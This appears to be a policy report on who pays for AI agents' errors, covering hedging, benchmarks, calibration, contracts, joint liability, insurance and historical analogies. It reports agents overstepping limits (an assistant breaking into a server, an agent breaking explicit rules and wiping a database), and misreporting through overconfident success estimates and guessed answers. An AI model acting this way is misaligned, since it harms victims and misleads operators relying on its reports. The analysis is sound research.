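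Under the reasonable reliance standard, an operator's liability depends partly on what its agent told the customer. Courts have not settled how far a general warning protects an operator, but suppose that flagging an answer as uncertain always shifts the loss to the customer. If a wrong answer would cost her $200 and she can check it for $5, the agent should flag answers that are less than 97.5% likely to be right. But flags cost the operator nothing, so it has a reason to flag even an answer that is 99.9% likely to be right. A customer who then checks that answer spends $5 to avoid an expected loss of 20 cents.

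Goldberg described the same risk among accountants, who can give a "qualified" opinion when they have reservations about a company's books. He thought that if qualifications protected accountants from liability, they would qualify every opinion, and the result might be only "a modest degradation of the language," as when a shop labels its smallest size "jumbo".

Courts could discourage blanket hedging by looking at how often flagged answers turn out to be wrong. With the selective flags described earlier, 30% of the flagged answers were wrong. If the agent flagged every answer, only 2% would be wrong, and a court could hold that such flags gave the agency no protection.

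Negligence leads to the same 97% threshold as strict liability if courts apply it perfectly. In the Hand formula, the burden is the $6 cost of a clerk and the expected harm is (1 − p) × $200. An agency that hands a clerk every question with p below 97% has taken due care and owes nothing for the errors that remain. But a court cannot observe p, so it will probably look at the agency's policies and test results.

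*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering guide, recommends that an agent hand over a decision if the chance of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. A court might regard this policy as good practice, but an agency could adopt it and still use meaningless confidence figures to estimate the chance of success.

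Test scores can mislead a court too. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they had to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students had labeled the right response to each. As a deliberate counterexample, Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looked for certain phrases and words suggesting risk. It agreed with the students on 69% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did.

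But 96 of the scenarios formed 48 pairs that differed in one important feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. The keyword rule changed its response in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of them. An operator that cared mainly about its score could install such a rule and end up with an agent that often asks at the wrong moments.

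*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) is a better kind of test because it penalizes both asking too much and asking too little. It measures what share of an agent's questions were relevant and what share of the task's obstacles those questions addressed. An agent that asks fifty questions per task scores poorly even if it addresses every obstacle. When the benchmark appeared in April 2026, no model did consistently well on both measures.

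When a consumer's agent hands off a decision, it goes to the operator herself. Alice would probably owe nothing under negligence to the victims of her assistant's break-in, so she has little financial reason to choose an agent that wakes her to ask first. Yet if a break-in had a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, waking her would have been well worth it. Her provider might therefore have to build in such an interruption.

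### Why models learned to guess

Operators that pay for errors want models that admit when they don't know, but the tests that developers use often favor guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, which tends to favor models that guess.

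OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on difficult factual questions. The first got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The second got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. An operator that pays $200 per error would save about $9,800 per hundred questions by using the second model, but would get two fewer right answers.

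Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

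Liability has the same effect as this penalty. An agency that earns $1 from a right answer and pays $200 for a wrong one faces a penalty of 200 points, which corresponds to a target of 99.5%. The best target in the night-time example, 94.8%, corresponds to a penalty of about 18. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match benchmark penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, application and users. Matching them is easier for an operator, since a travel agency knows roughly what a mistake about a ticket costs.

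It is less clear that a model will follow the target. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models from late 2025 4,326 factual questions and told them the penalty for errors. The models declined more questions when the penalty was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

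The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When they didn't mention scoring, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. An operator liable for errors would want this method, though a developer competing on accuracy would reject it because of the seven-point drop in right answers.

Training a model to reason at length can also make it less likely to abstain. Ravikumar cites a study of 20 datasets in which such training reduced abstention by 24% on average, though the average comes from only two pairs of models.

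### What recent tests have found

Models have become much better at answering hard factual questions without inventing facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When the benchmark launched, leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, which omits questions that had become too easy, with a score of 67 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

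Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and, by inference, about 12% incorrectly, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time. But this measure can make a model that knows little look good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third at 8%, probably because it declines most questions.

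Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, but about 13% of its definite answers are wrong. Under the 18-point penalty that suits the travel agency, it would score worse than a model that declined every question. It might decline more often if told about that penalty, and fare questions are easier when an agent can look up the rules. Even so, an agency cannot choose a model by net score alone, because that score deducts only one point per error, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

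Agents that carry out long tasks have been badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested them on 100 difficult programming tasks and had each model estimate afterwards whether the work had succeeded.

| Model | Average estimated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

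The agents were 5.5 times as likely to confidently predict success on a task they had failed as to doubt one they had completed. Developers have since released several new generations of these models, so the exact gaps are probably out of date.

Pochampally's tests measured how often models from mid-2026 asked for approval. Depending on the model, the models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have asked or refused. They also held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the students would have acted. The students often disagreed with each other, so these figures are a rough guide to what users want.

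All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from asking in 47.5% of its judgments to asking in 4.2% of the tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, and Pochampally could not tell which difference caused the drops. In a negligence case, an expert should therefore watch the agent work rather than ask it what it would do.

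The three models that Pochampally tested did much better with written rules, making the right decision 97% to 100% of the time when a policy stated exactly which actions needed approval. An operator that lets the agent judge which actions need approval may find it hard to show due care. But PocketOS's agent broke explicit rules, so a technical block is still safer for the most damaging actions.

### If the stated confidence is wrong

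An operator should use past results to correct its agent's reported confidence before applying a 97% threshold to it. As Ravikumar points out, a model with inaccurate confidence isn't really abstaining below the threshold, however often it abstains. Suppose the agency checks a large sample of old answers and finds that those with 98% confidence were right 90% of the time, while those with 99.5% confidence were right 97% of the time. It should then let the agent answer only when the agent reports at least 99.5% confidence.

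This correction works only if answers with higher stated confidence are more often right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was useful for ranking cases this way, although consistently too high to read as a probability. Correction is much harder if the agent reports nearly the same confidence every time. In the programming tests, Gemini 3 Pro's confidence before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

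The agency would also have to repeat the exercise whenever it changed the agent. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident, so a cutoff that was safe before the agency added a search tool may be too low afterwards.

Developers can train models to report more accurate confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence c at every step of a task and rewarded it with

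1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is highest when the agent reports exactly p. In a simulated household, this kind of training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. The agent mostly learned to recognize tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

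A gap of 12 points is still too large for a threshold of 97%. Most travel agencies also cannot retrain the model they use, so they depend on its developer for this kind of improvement.

When the possible loss is very large, no practical test can show that an agent is reliable enough to act unchecked. An order for 360 unwanted rooms would waste $54,000, so the agent should skip a $6 check by a clerk only if it is at least 99.99% likely to be right. The agency would need tens of thousands of past group bookings to verify that figure. Sending every group booking to a person is simpler, whatever confidence the agent reports.

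Even a perfectly calibrated agent cannot account for facts that its tools don't show. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. In one version, the search showed only one reservation but gave the total as two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half their attempts. When the search listed both reservations, only six did.

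Three of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never cancelled a reservation in either version. But when the search returned one reservation and gave no sign of another, they went ahead at least 93% of the time. Zhao and colleagues show that if a search gives exactly the same result for one matching record as for two, no agent can be more cautious in the second case before it asks the user.

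Under American agency law, a human agent is expected to stop if she should realize that an instruction may have more than one meaning. A court could apply a similar rule to an AI agent that saw a count of two reservations and cancelled anyway. If the search hid the other reservation, whoever designed the search is at fault, and that may be the operator.

When two records matched, telling the earlier agents to act only on what the user's words authorized cut their rate of acting from 54% to 9%. It also made them hold back more often when only one record matched, the same kind of excessive caution that strict liability can encourage. Better search tools avoided much of this trade-off. In a simulated shop, two customers shared a name and zip code, and the search returned the wrong one first. Earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also required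 the customer's street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and zip code, provided the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

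## How should the loss be divided among operator, provider, developer and insurer?

A travel agency depends on a developer for a model that signals when its output is uncertain, and on a provider for the tools around that model. If the law makes only the agency pay for errors, the developer and provider may have little reason to prevent them. How much reason they have depends on the agreements among the three companies and on whom else a victim can sue.

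### Who can prevent which error

The developer trains the model, so it has the most influence over how well the agent follows instructions, how accurately it states its confidence, and when it refuses. The provider chooses the agent's tools and builds the software that can block a dangerous action. The operator gives the agent its task, its passwords, and its spending limit, and decides who checks its work. The table gives examples for the six kinds of error.

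| Kind of error | What the developer can do | What the provider can do | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Train the model to admit doubt | Add a tool that searches the fare rules | Keep the fare rules up to date |
| Act beyond instructions | Train the model to follow instructions | Block payments that nobody has approved | Set a spending limit |
| Bad bargain within instructions | Train the model to negotiate | Add a price comparison | Send large deals to a manager |
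| Technical malfunction | Test updates before release | Halt sales when a price feed fails | Respond to alerts |
| Outsider's manipulation | Train the model to ignore commands hidden in web pages | Keep card numbers away from the web browser | Limit which sites the agent visits |
| Harm to a stranger | Train the model to refuse to break into systems | Restrict which systems the agent can reach | Keep unneeded passwords away from the agent |

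Usually more than one party could have prevented an error, but at very different costs. Suppose better training would prevent 400 of the 1,000 errors that remain after the automated check, as many as the $250,000 human review would catch. The training costs the developer $30 million a year. If 1,000 businesses like the travel agency use the model, the training costs $30,000 per business and prevents $80,000 of harm at each. But training can't keep the model up to date with a refund rule that an airline changed this morning, whereas the agency can correct the rule by updating a file.

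Gabison and Xian point out that users may have difficulty spotting defects in an agent, and may be unable to change how it works even if they find one. That is a reason to make suppliers bear the loss, but suppliers cannot anticipate every use of their agents, so they would be accepting risks they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian conclude that the companies should divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable when there is no contract.

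### How an operator's liability reaches the developer

Suppose the agency is strictly liable and every victim claims. The better model would save it $80,000 a year in compensation, so the agency would pay up to that much more for the model. If the developer charges each of the 1,000 businesses an extra $50,000, it earns $50 million from training that costs $30 million. The developer therefore improves the model even though no victim can sue the developer. This follows from the Coase theorem, which says that if people can bargain cheaply and know the facts, they will agree on the efficient precaution whoever is liable at first.

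The incentive weakens if the operator does not pay for the whole loss. If only one victim in four files a claim, the better model saves each business $20,000, or $20 million in total, and the developer cannot recover its $30 million. The problem is worse under negligence, because an agency that runs the automated check already owes nothing for the remaining errors and has no legal reason to pay for a model that makes fewer of them. A court could change that by treating the choice of an inferior model as careless, but it would have to know which models were better at the time.

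The agency also has to know which model is better. If it cannot tell, a developer can back its claims with an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal liability. Covering every error would cost the better developer $120,000 a year per agency and its rival $200,000, so the better developer can charge less for the indemnity. But if the developer covered everything, the agency would have no financial reason to run its automated check. A sensible indemnity would cover only part of each loss, or cover only agencies that run the check.

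Competition among developers also affects who bears the loss. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expected a handful of developers to supply the models behind most agents. A developer without close rivals still has some reason to improve its model, because it can charge more for a better one. But its customers have little power to demand an indemnity, and if every developer offers the same terms, they can't get better ones by switching.

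### What suppliers promise

Current terms of service put most of the risk of errors on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, make users of its agents "responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf." Users must set clear instructions and limits, and review what the agent does. They are also responsible for its purchases and must promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment company.

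Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave business customers to decide "where human review is appropriate." Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and does not promise that their answers are accurate. Where the law allows, the terms exclude claims for lost profits and lost data, and limit each side's total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as to breach of contract.

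Suppose the travel agency pays $10,000 a year for its model. Even if the agency proved that careless training had cost it $80,000 in compensation, it could recover at most $10,000. A company that lost its database, as PocketOS did, might recover nothing for the data.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers has a similar 12-month limit but lifts it for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. It also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they build. If a traveller sued the agency and OpenAI over the booking agent, the agency might therefore have to pay OpenAI's share as well as its own. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower, covering claims about data the customer supplied and about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

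Both companies do indemnify business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. The developer chose the training data, so it controls much of that risk. The cost of a false statement depends more on the customer's business, which may be why neither company offers to cover it. The same reasoning would support a narrower promise, such as covering losses when an agent breaks an explicit instruction.

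These disclaimers still leave the developer some incentive to improve its model, since an agency that pays for errors will pay more for a model it knows to be better. They do the most harm when the agency can't compare models, because a developer's willingness to pay for mistakes would then have been useful evidence of quality.

The reasonable reliance standard is also affected by a clause in which Anthropic requires its business customers to tell their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. If courts accepted that warning as a complete defense, the agency would not pay extra for accuracy, and the developer's standard contract would have removed the developer's reason to improve.

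A disclaimer generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. The cloud company whose servers Alice's assistant broke into never accepted the developer's terms, so it can still sue the developer in tort.

### Dividing damages among several defendants

Suppose the cloud company loses $1 million, and a court finds the provider 60% at fault, the developer 30% and the operator 10%. Under proportionate liability, each pays its own share. If the provider is bankrupt, the cloud company receives $400,000 and bears the other $600,000.

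Under joint and several liability, the cloud company can collect the whole $1 million from any of the three. Whoever pays can then demand that the others reimburse their shares, which is called contribution. If the provider is bankrupt, the developer and the operator must cover its $600,000 share between them. The result can be harsh. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defendant who was 1% at fault has to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the main culprit has much less money.

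Joint liability gives solvent companies a reason to supervise their business partners. A developer that might have to pay for a provider's carelessness can refuse to supply the provider or insist that it carry insurance. The developer might also refuse small firms that are careful but cannot prove it. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress adopt joint and several liability for harms involving AI, and consider limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities.

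The law must decide how to set each party's share, whichever rule applies to bankrupt defendants. Fixed percentages weaken everyone's incentives. Suppose $30 million of training would prevent $80 million of harm. A developer that always paid 30% of the loss would save only $24 million by doing the training, so it would skip it. Shares based on fault avoid this problem if courts judge fault correctly. When the provider and the operator have both been careful, a developer that skipped the training is the only party at fault and owes the full $80 million.

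Colorado has chosen to divide liability by relative fault in one kind of case. Its replacement for the state's AI Act, approved on May 14, 2026, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. If a rejected job applicant sues for discrimination and automated technology materially influenced the decision, the court must divide fault between developers and operators. The law creates no new joint and several liability. It also voids contracts that shift one company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other, with an exception for developers whose customers used the system in unintended ways. Both companies may still buy insurance.

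In Colorado, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, therefore considers it critical for developers to describe intended uses clearly. Good descriptions would help operators choose suitable systems. A developer could also try to escape liability by describing its product narrowly, but a company that advertised its agent for hiring could not avoid the law by leaving hiring out of the manual.

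Under relative fault, jurors must judge each party's conduct, and AI may distract them. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American participants to divide fault in written cases such as a faked kidnapping and a data loss. At first, 36% put some blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that software cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

Where people had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the person who prompted the system in 27% to 73% of responses, depending on how the researchers counted. A victim who is partly blamed receives less compensation. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate with other jurors, so a real jury might do better. But the result suggests a company could gain from portraying its agent as an independent actor even where the law forbids that as a defense.

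#### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), a product liability bill for AI, divides responsibility mainly by role. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which includes many providers. An operator that uses the system as the developer intended does not count as modifying or misusing it. The travel agency would therefore owe nothing under this bill for running its agent without the automated check, although it might still have to pay under state law.

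If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the agency could have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, according to *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill. The agency could ask the developer for reimbursement, but that is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. This gives operators a reason to buy from companies that can pay, which could help victims but make it harder for new developers to find customers. If the developer is solvent and before the court, and the operator has neither modified nor misused the system, the court must dismiss the claim against the operator.

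The bill is less clear when both companies are at fault. It would make each "jointly and severally liable" for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." Joint and several liability ordinarily means that each party can be made to pay the others' portions too, so courts would have to decide whether a company owes only its own portion. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, and a limit of 12 months' fees would be clearly open to challenge.

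#### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model caused harm, any developers, distributors and operators whose own conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause would be jointly and severally liable. They would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, what each could know about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm.

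The bill would void any contract that requires another company in the chain to indemnify the developer for this liability. A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and written instructions would not count as alterations. The developer would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against the developer if they were missing.

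The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm exempts operators, but the bill summarized in its two-page *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) does not. The summary first says that liability falls only on the developers of the most powerful models, but then lists operators among those who can be jointly liable. The bill's term "deployer" covers anyone who uses such a model, even for personal purposes, so it includes Alice. She would owe nothing unless a court found that her conduct was a proximate cause of the break-in, but in that case the cloud company could demand the whole $1 million from her. An exemption for consumers would solve this.

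The bill does not define harm and otherwise relies on each state's product liability law, which generally excludes purely financial loss. A traveller who lost $200 on a ticket probably could not recover it under the bill.

### When everyone was careful

Dividing damages by fault does not help a victim if nobody was at fault. In 2022, the law and economics scholars Guerra, Parisi and Pi proposed a rule for such accidents involving robots. Under their rule, operators and victims bear the losses that their own carelessness causes, and the manufacturer pays if they were all careful. They call this manufacturer residual liability, and its main purpose is to make manufacturers invest in safer designs.

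Applied to AI agents, the rule would fill the gap that negligence leaves. The travel agency still buys the automated check, because without it the agency would be careless and have to pay. The developer pays for the 1,000 errors that remain. Across 1,000 similar businesses, such errors cost $200 million a year. The better training would reduce that by $80 million, so the developer spends $30 million on it. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would similarly make developers pay even when they have taken reasonable care.

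The rule can also discourage excessive use. If the developer expects to pay $2 per conversation in compensation, it will try to add $2 to its price. If it succeeds, the agency will drop conversations about seat upgrades, which bring in only $1.50 each.

This works less well if the developer charges all its customers the same price. Suppose half of them run agents whose errors cost $20 each, the other half run agents whose errors cost $380 each, and 1% of answers are wrong. The right surcharges are 20 cents and $3.80 per conversation. A uniform $2 surcharge would discourage harmless uses and subsidize risky ones. A provider that sells agents only to travel agencies knows more about the cost of their errors, so it could set a better price and bargain with the developer for a better model. But it may be too small to pay $200 million.

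Residual liability also doesn't remove the need to judge how carefully the agency supervised its AI agent. The developer would have good reason to argue that the agency was careless, since winning would move the loss back to the agency.

### How an insurer can make an operator careful

Insurance can cover losses that an operator cannot pay. Whether it also prevents errors depends on what the insurer can see. The firm with $100,000 in assets that would not spend $5,000 to remove a 1% yearly risk of a $1 million data leak won't choose to buy full insurance either, because a fair premium would be $10,000, ten times what the firm itself expects to lose.

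If the law requires the firm to insure the full $1 million, the result depends on the premium.

| What the insurer can verify | Premium without the safeguard | Premium with the safeguard | Does the firm buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the safeguard is in place | $10,000 | Close to $0 | Yes |
| Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |

In the second case the insurance pays victims but does not prevent leaks. It can even make an operator less careful, because someone else now pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers often respond with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. That is not enough here, because even a deductible equal to everything the firm owns would add only $1,000 to its expected costs.

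In Trout's account, the net effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can inspect a customer's systems, require certain safeguards, give advice, and refuse claims from customers who broke the policy's conditions. They can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. For an AI agent, an insurer could run its own test questions before setting the premium and ask for logs every month.

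These efforts can do the most good where other incentives are weak, such as when a firm can't pay for a disaster, expects the government to rescue it, underestimates rare events or cuts corners to keep up with competitors. Trout finds much less potential for small risks and for harm to a product's own users, and the agency's $200 errors fit that description. An insurer would collect about $200,000 a year in premiums, keep some to cover its own costs and pay most of the money back in claims. A policy covering break-ins or data leaks could change behavior more.

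Insurers do not always use the tools they have. Trout cites critics who say some insurers have charged too little to win customers, accepted box-checking in place of real precautions, and even encouraged customers to hide information. For the largest developers, Trout favors compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, sold by a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer owns. He also finds that insurers regulate best when the law makes one party liable without proof of fault. When several parties are jointly liable, their insurers can end up arguing about whose customer caused the harm.

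Losses are harder to insure when many operators use the same model. Weil and colleagues warn that when only a few developers supply most agents, the failure of one model could affect many applications at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 10 claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the operators use the same model and fail together, it faces a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $1 billion available. It may therefore charge much more or decline to cover the risk.

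Weil and colleagues nevertheless support compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, with premiums tied to safety standards. Several of them worked for a Japanese insurance group, which would gain from such a requirement.

### Exclusions and special policies

Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover physical injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation, so they would rarely have covered a wrong answer about a refund. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025. It matters more to the travel agency because it was meant for policies that cover professional mistakes.

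Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If an agent answered 95% of questions correctly when the insurer assessed it and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay. The operator would still bear the cost of errors made by an agent that stayed at 95%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, combines insurance with a safety standard for agents.

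A policy like Armilla's protects an operator against a bad model update, which the operator can do little to prevent. The operator still bears the loss from ordinary errors, which it can reduce by checking answers. This division is sensible if the initial assessment used the kind of questions customers actually ask the agent.

### Companies run by AI agents

A victim can collect from an operator or its insurer only if she can find out whose agent harmed her. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose AI agent offers to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody acknowledges the agent that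 authorized the change.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. Victims could trace the certificate to identifiable human owners, so they would know whom to sue. The owners themselves could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

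The proposal is also meant to deter the agents. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so one that manages an A-corp would avoid actions that might cost the company damages, and would give control only to other agents that share its goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their assets and close.

However, an A-corp could weaken deterrence for its human owners. Suppose the travel agency puts its agent into an A-corp with $50,000 in assets, and the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million data leak. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the A-corp's expected loss is only $500. Even a large business could limit its losses to the A-corp's assets, unless a court found the business itself careless. It could also withdraw the A-corp's profits regularly, leaving little for a victim to recover.

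The threat of damages might make up for this by deterring the agent, depending on how the agent makes decisions. An agent that plans over many months and protects its budget might respond. One that works on a single task may ignore the company's future, and an overconfident one will underestimate the chance of causing harm. Alice's assistant, which broke into a server because booking might fill up at midnight, might have done the same with an A-corp's money at stake.

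The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would forbid treating an AI model as a legal person. That might not rule out A-corps, because the legal person would be the company, not the model that runs it. A state that allowed A-corps could require each one to carry $1 million of insurance before receiving a certificate. The victims of the data leak could then recover their losses in full. An insurer that could verify the $5,000 safeguard would charge the travel agency's A-corp much less for having it.

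## What happened when liability for errors was shifted in other fields?

The hypothetical travel agency knows what every precaution costs and always picks the cheapest option. Real businesses know less, and habit or a cautious lawyer can change what they do. Banking, medicine and manufacturing offer some evidence of how people respond to liability, because courts and legislatures there have shifted the cost of errors from one party to another and researchers have studied the effects.

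| Field | Difference in liability | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals, while British banks often did not | More effective care by the liable banks |
| Bank transfers | British payment firms became liable to most scam victims | More care, though some fraud may have moved elsewhere |
| Military hospitals | Some patients could not sue their doctors | Less testing, which suggests that doctors test other patients defensively |
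| Small aircraft | Makers stopped being liable for planes over 18 years old | More care by owners, and makers returned to the market |
| Medical implants | Suppliers of materials faced a wave of lawsuits | Lost innovation |

### Cash machines that were never wrong

In the 1980s and early 1990s, bank customers in several countries found cash withdrawals on their statements that they said they had not made. The banks ran the cash machines and kept the records, so customers could hardly show what had gone wrong, and the side with the burden of proof usually lost.

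In the United States, Dorothy Judd sued Citibank over disputed withdrawals. The judge held that the bank could not rely on claiming that its systems were infallible, because that put an "unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. Federal rules then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, reported in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that British banks, by contrast, told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

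Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* reports that American banks suffered much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers bore the burden of proof. The American banks also spent less on security, even though a bank that pays for fraud has more reason to prevent it. British banks spent part of their money on the wrong things. They bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* explains that British banks wanted the hardware mainly as proof of diligence when they fought customers' claims. Most frauds exploited blunders in design and management, or involved dishonest staff.

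The difference in spending still puzzled Anderson years later. *Security Economics* reports that the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard as the explanation, with British banks becoming careless because they were shielded from the cost of fraud.

The banks also learned little about their errors, because they kept no central record of complaints. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two withdrawals a day out of three million. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the banks raised the figure to one in 34,000, about 44 times the minister's rate. Anderson guessed that it was one in 10,000.

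False refund claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, though British bankers had warned that automatic refunds would lead to a huge number of them.

The comparison is not controlled, because American and British banks also differed in other ways. Anderson relied on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, on victims' statements and on published material, and he did the research as an expert for the customers who were suing. Still, the customers were in much the same position as someone who deals with an AI agent, because the operator holds the logs and the customer can't see why the agent failed. The case also suggests that an operator's security budget is a poor measure of its care.

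### Britain's refund rule for transfer scams

In October 2024 Britain moved closer to the American approach for a different kind of fraud. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the criminal controls. Before the change, a bank could refuse a refund because the customer had approved the payment, unless the bank had joined a voluntary code. In 2023 members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses. Other firms refunded 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee.

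Under the new rule, the sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was not careful enough, but neither exception applies when the customer's vulnerability made it hard for her to protect herself. This is close to strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to test whether the rule worked. The firm's *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, allowing for seasonal changes. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year.

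The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no control group and instead looked at which firms improved most. Among the five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments, the rate fell by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23%. Some of this pattern would probably have appeared anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better in the next one. But the worst firms had started with rates 25 to 40 times those of the best, which is hard to explain by bad luck.

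Firms' own accounts also suggest that the rule changed their behavior. One firm that had not joined the code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm began to hold back risky payments and monitor incoming money. It told the evaluators that its losses were about half what it had forecast. Code members, which already refunded many victims, more often said that the rule sped up work they had planned. They reacted most clearly in their role as the firms receiving fraudulent payments, for which they had generally paid nothing before.

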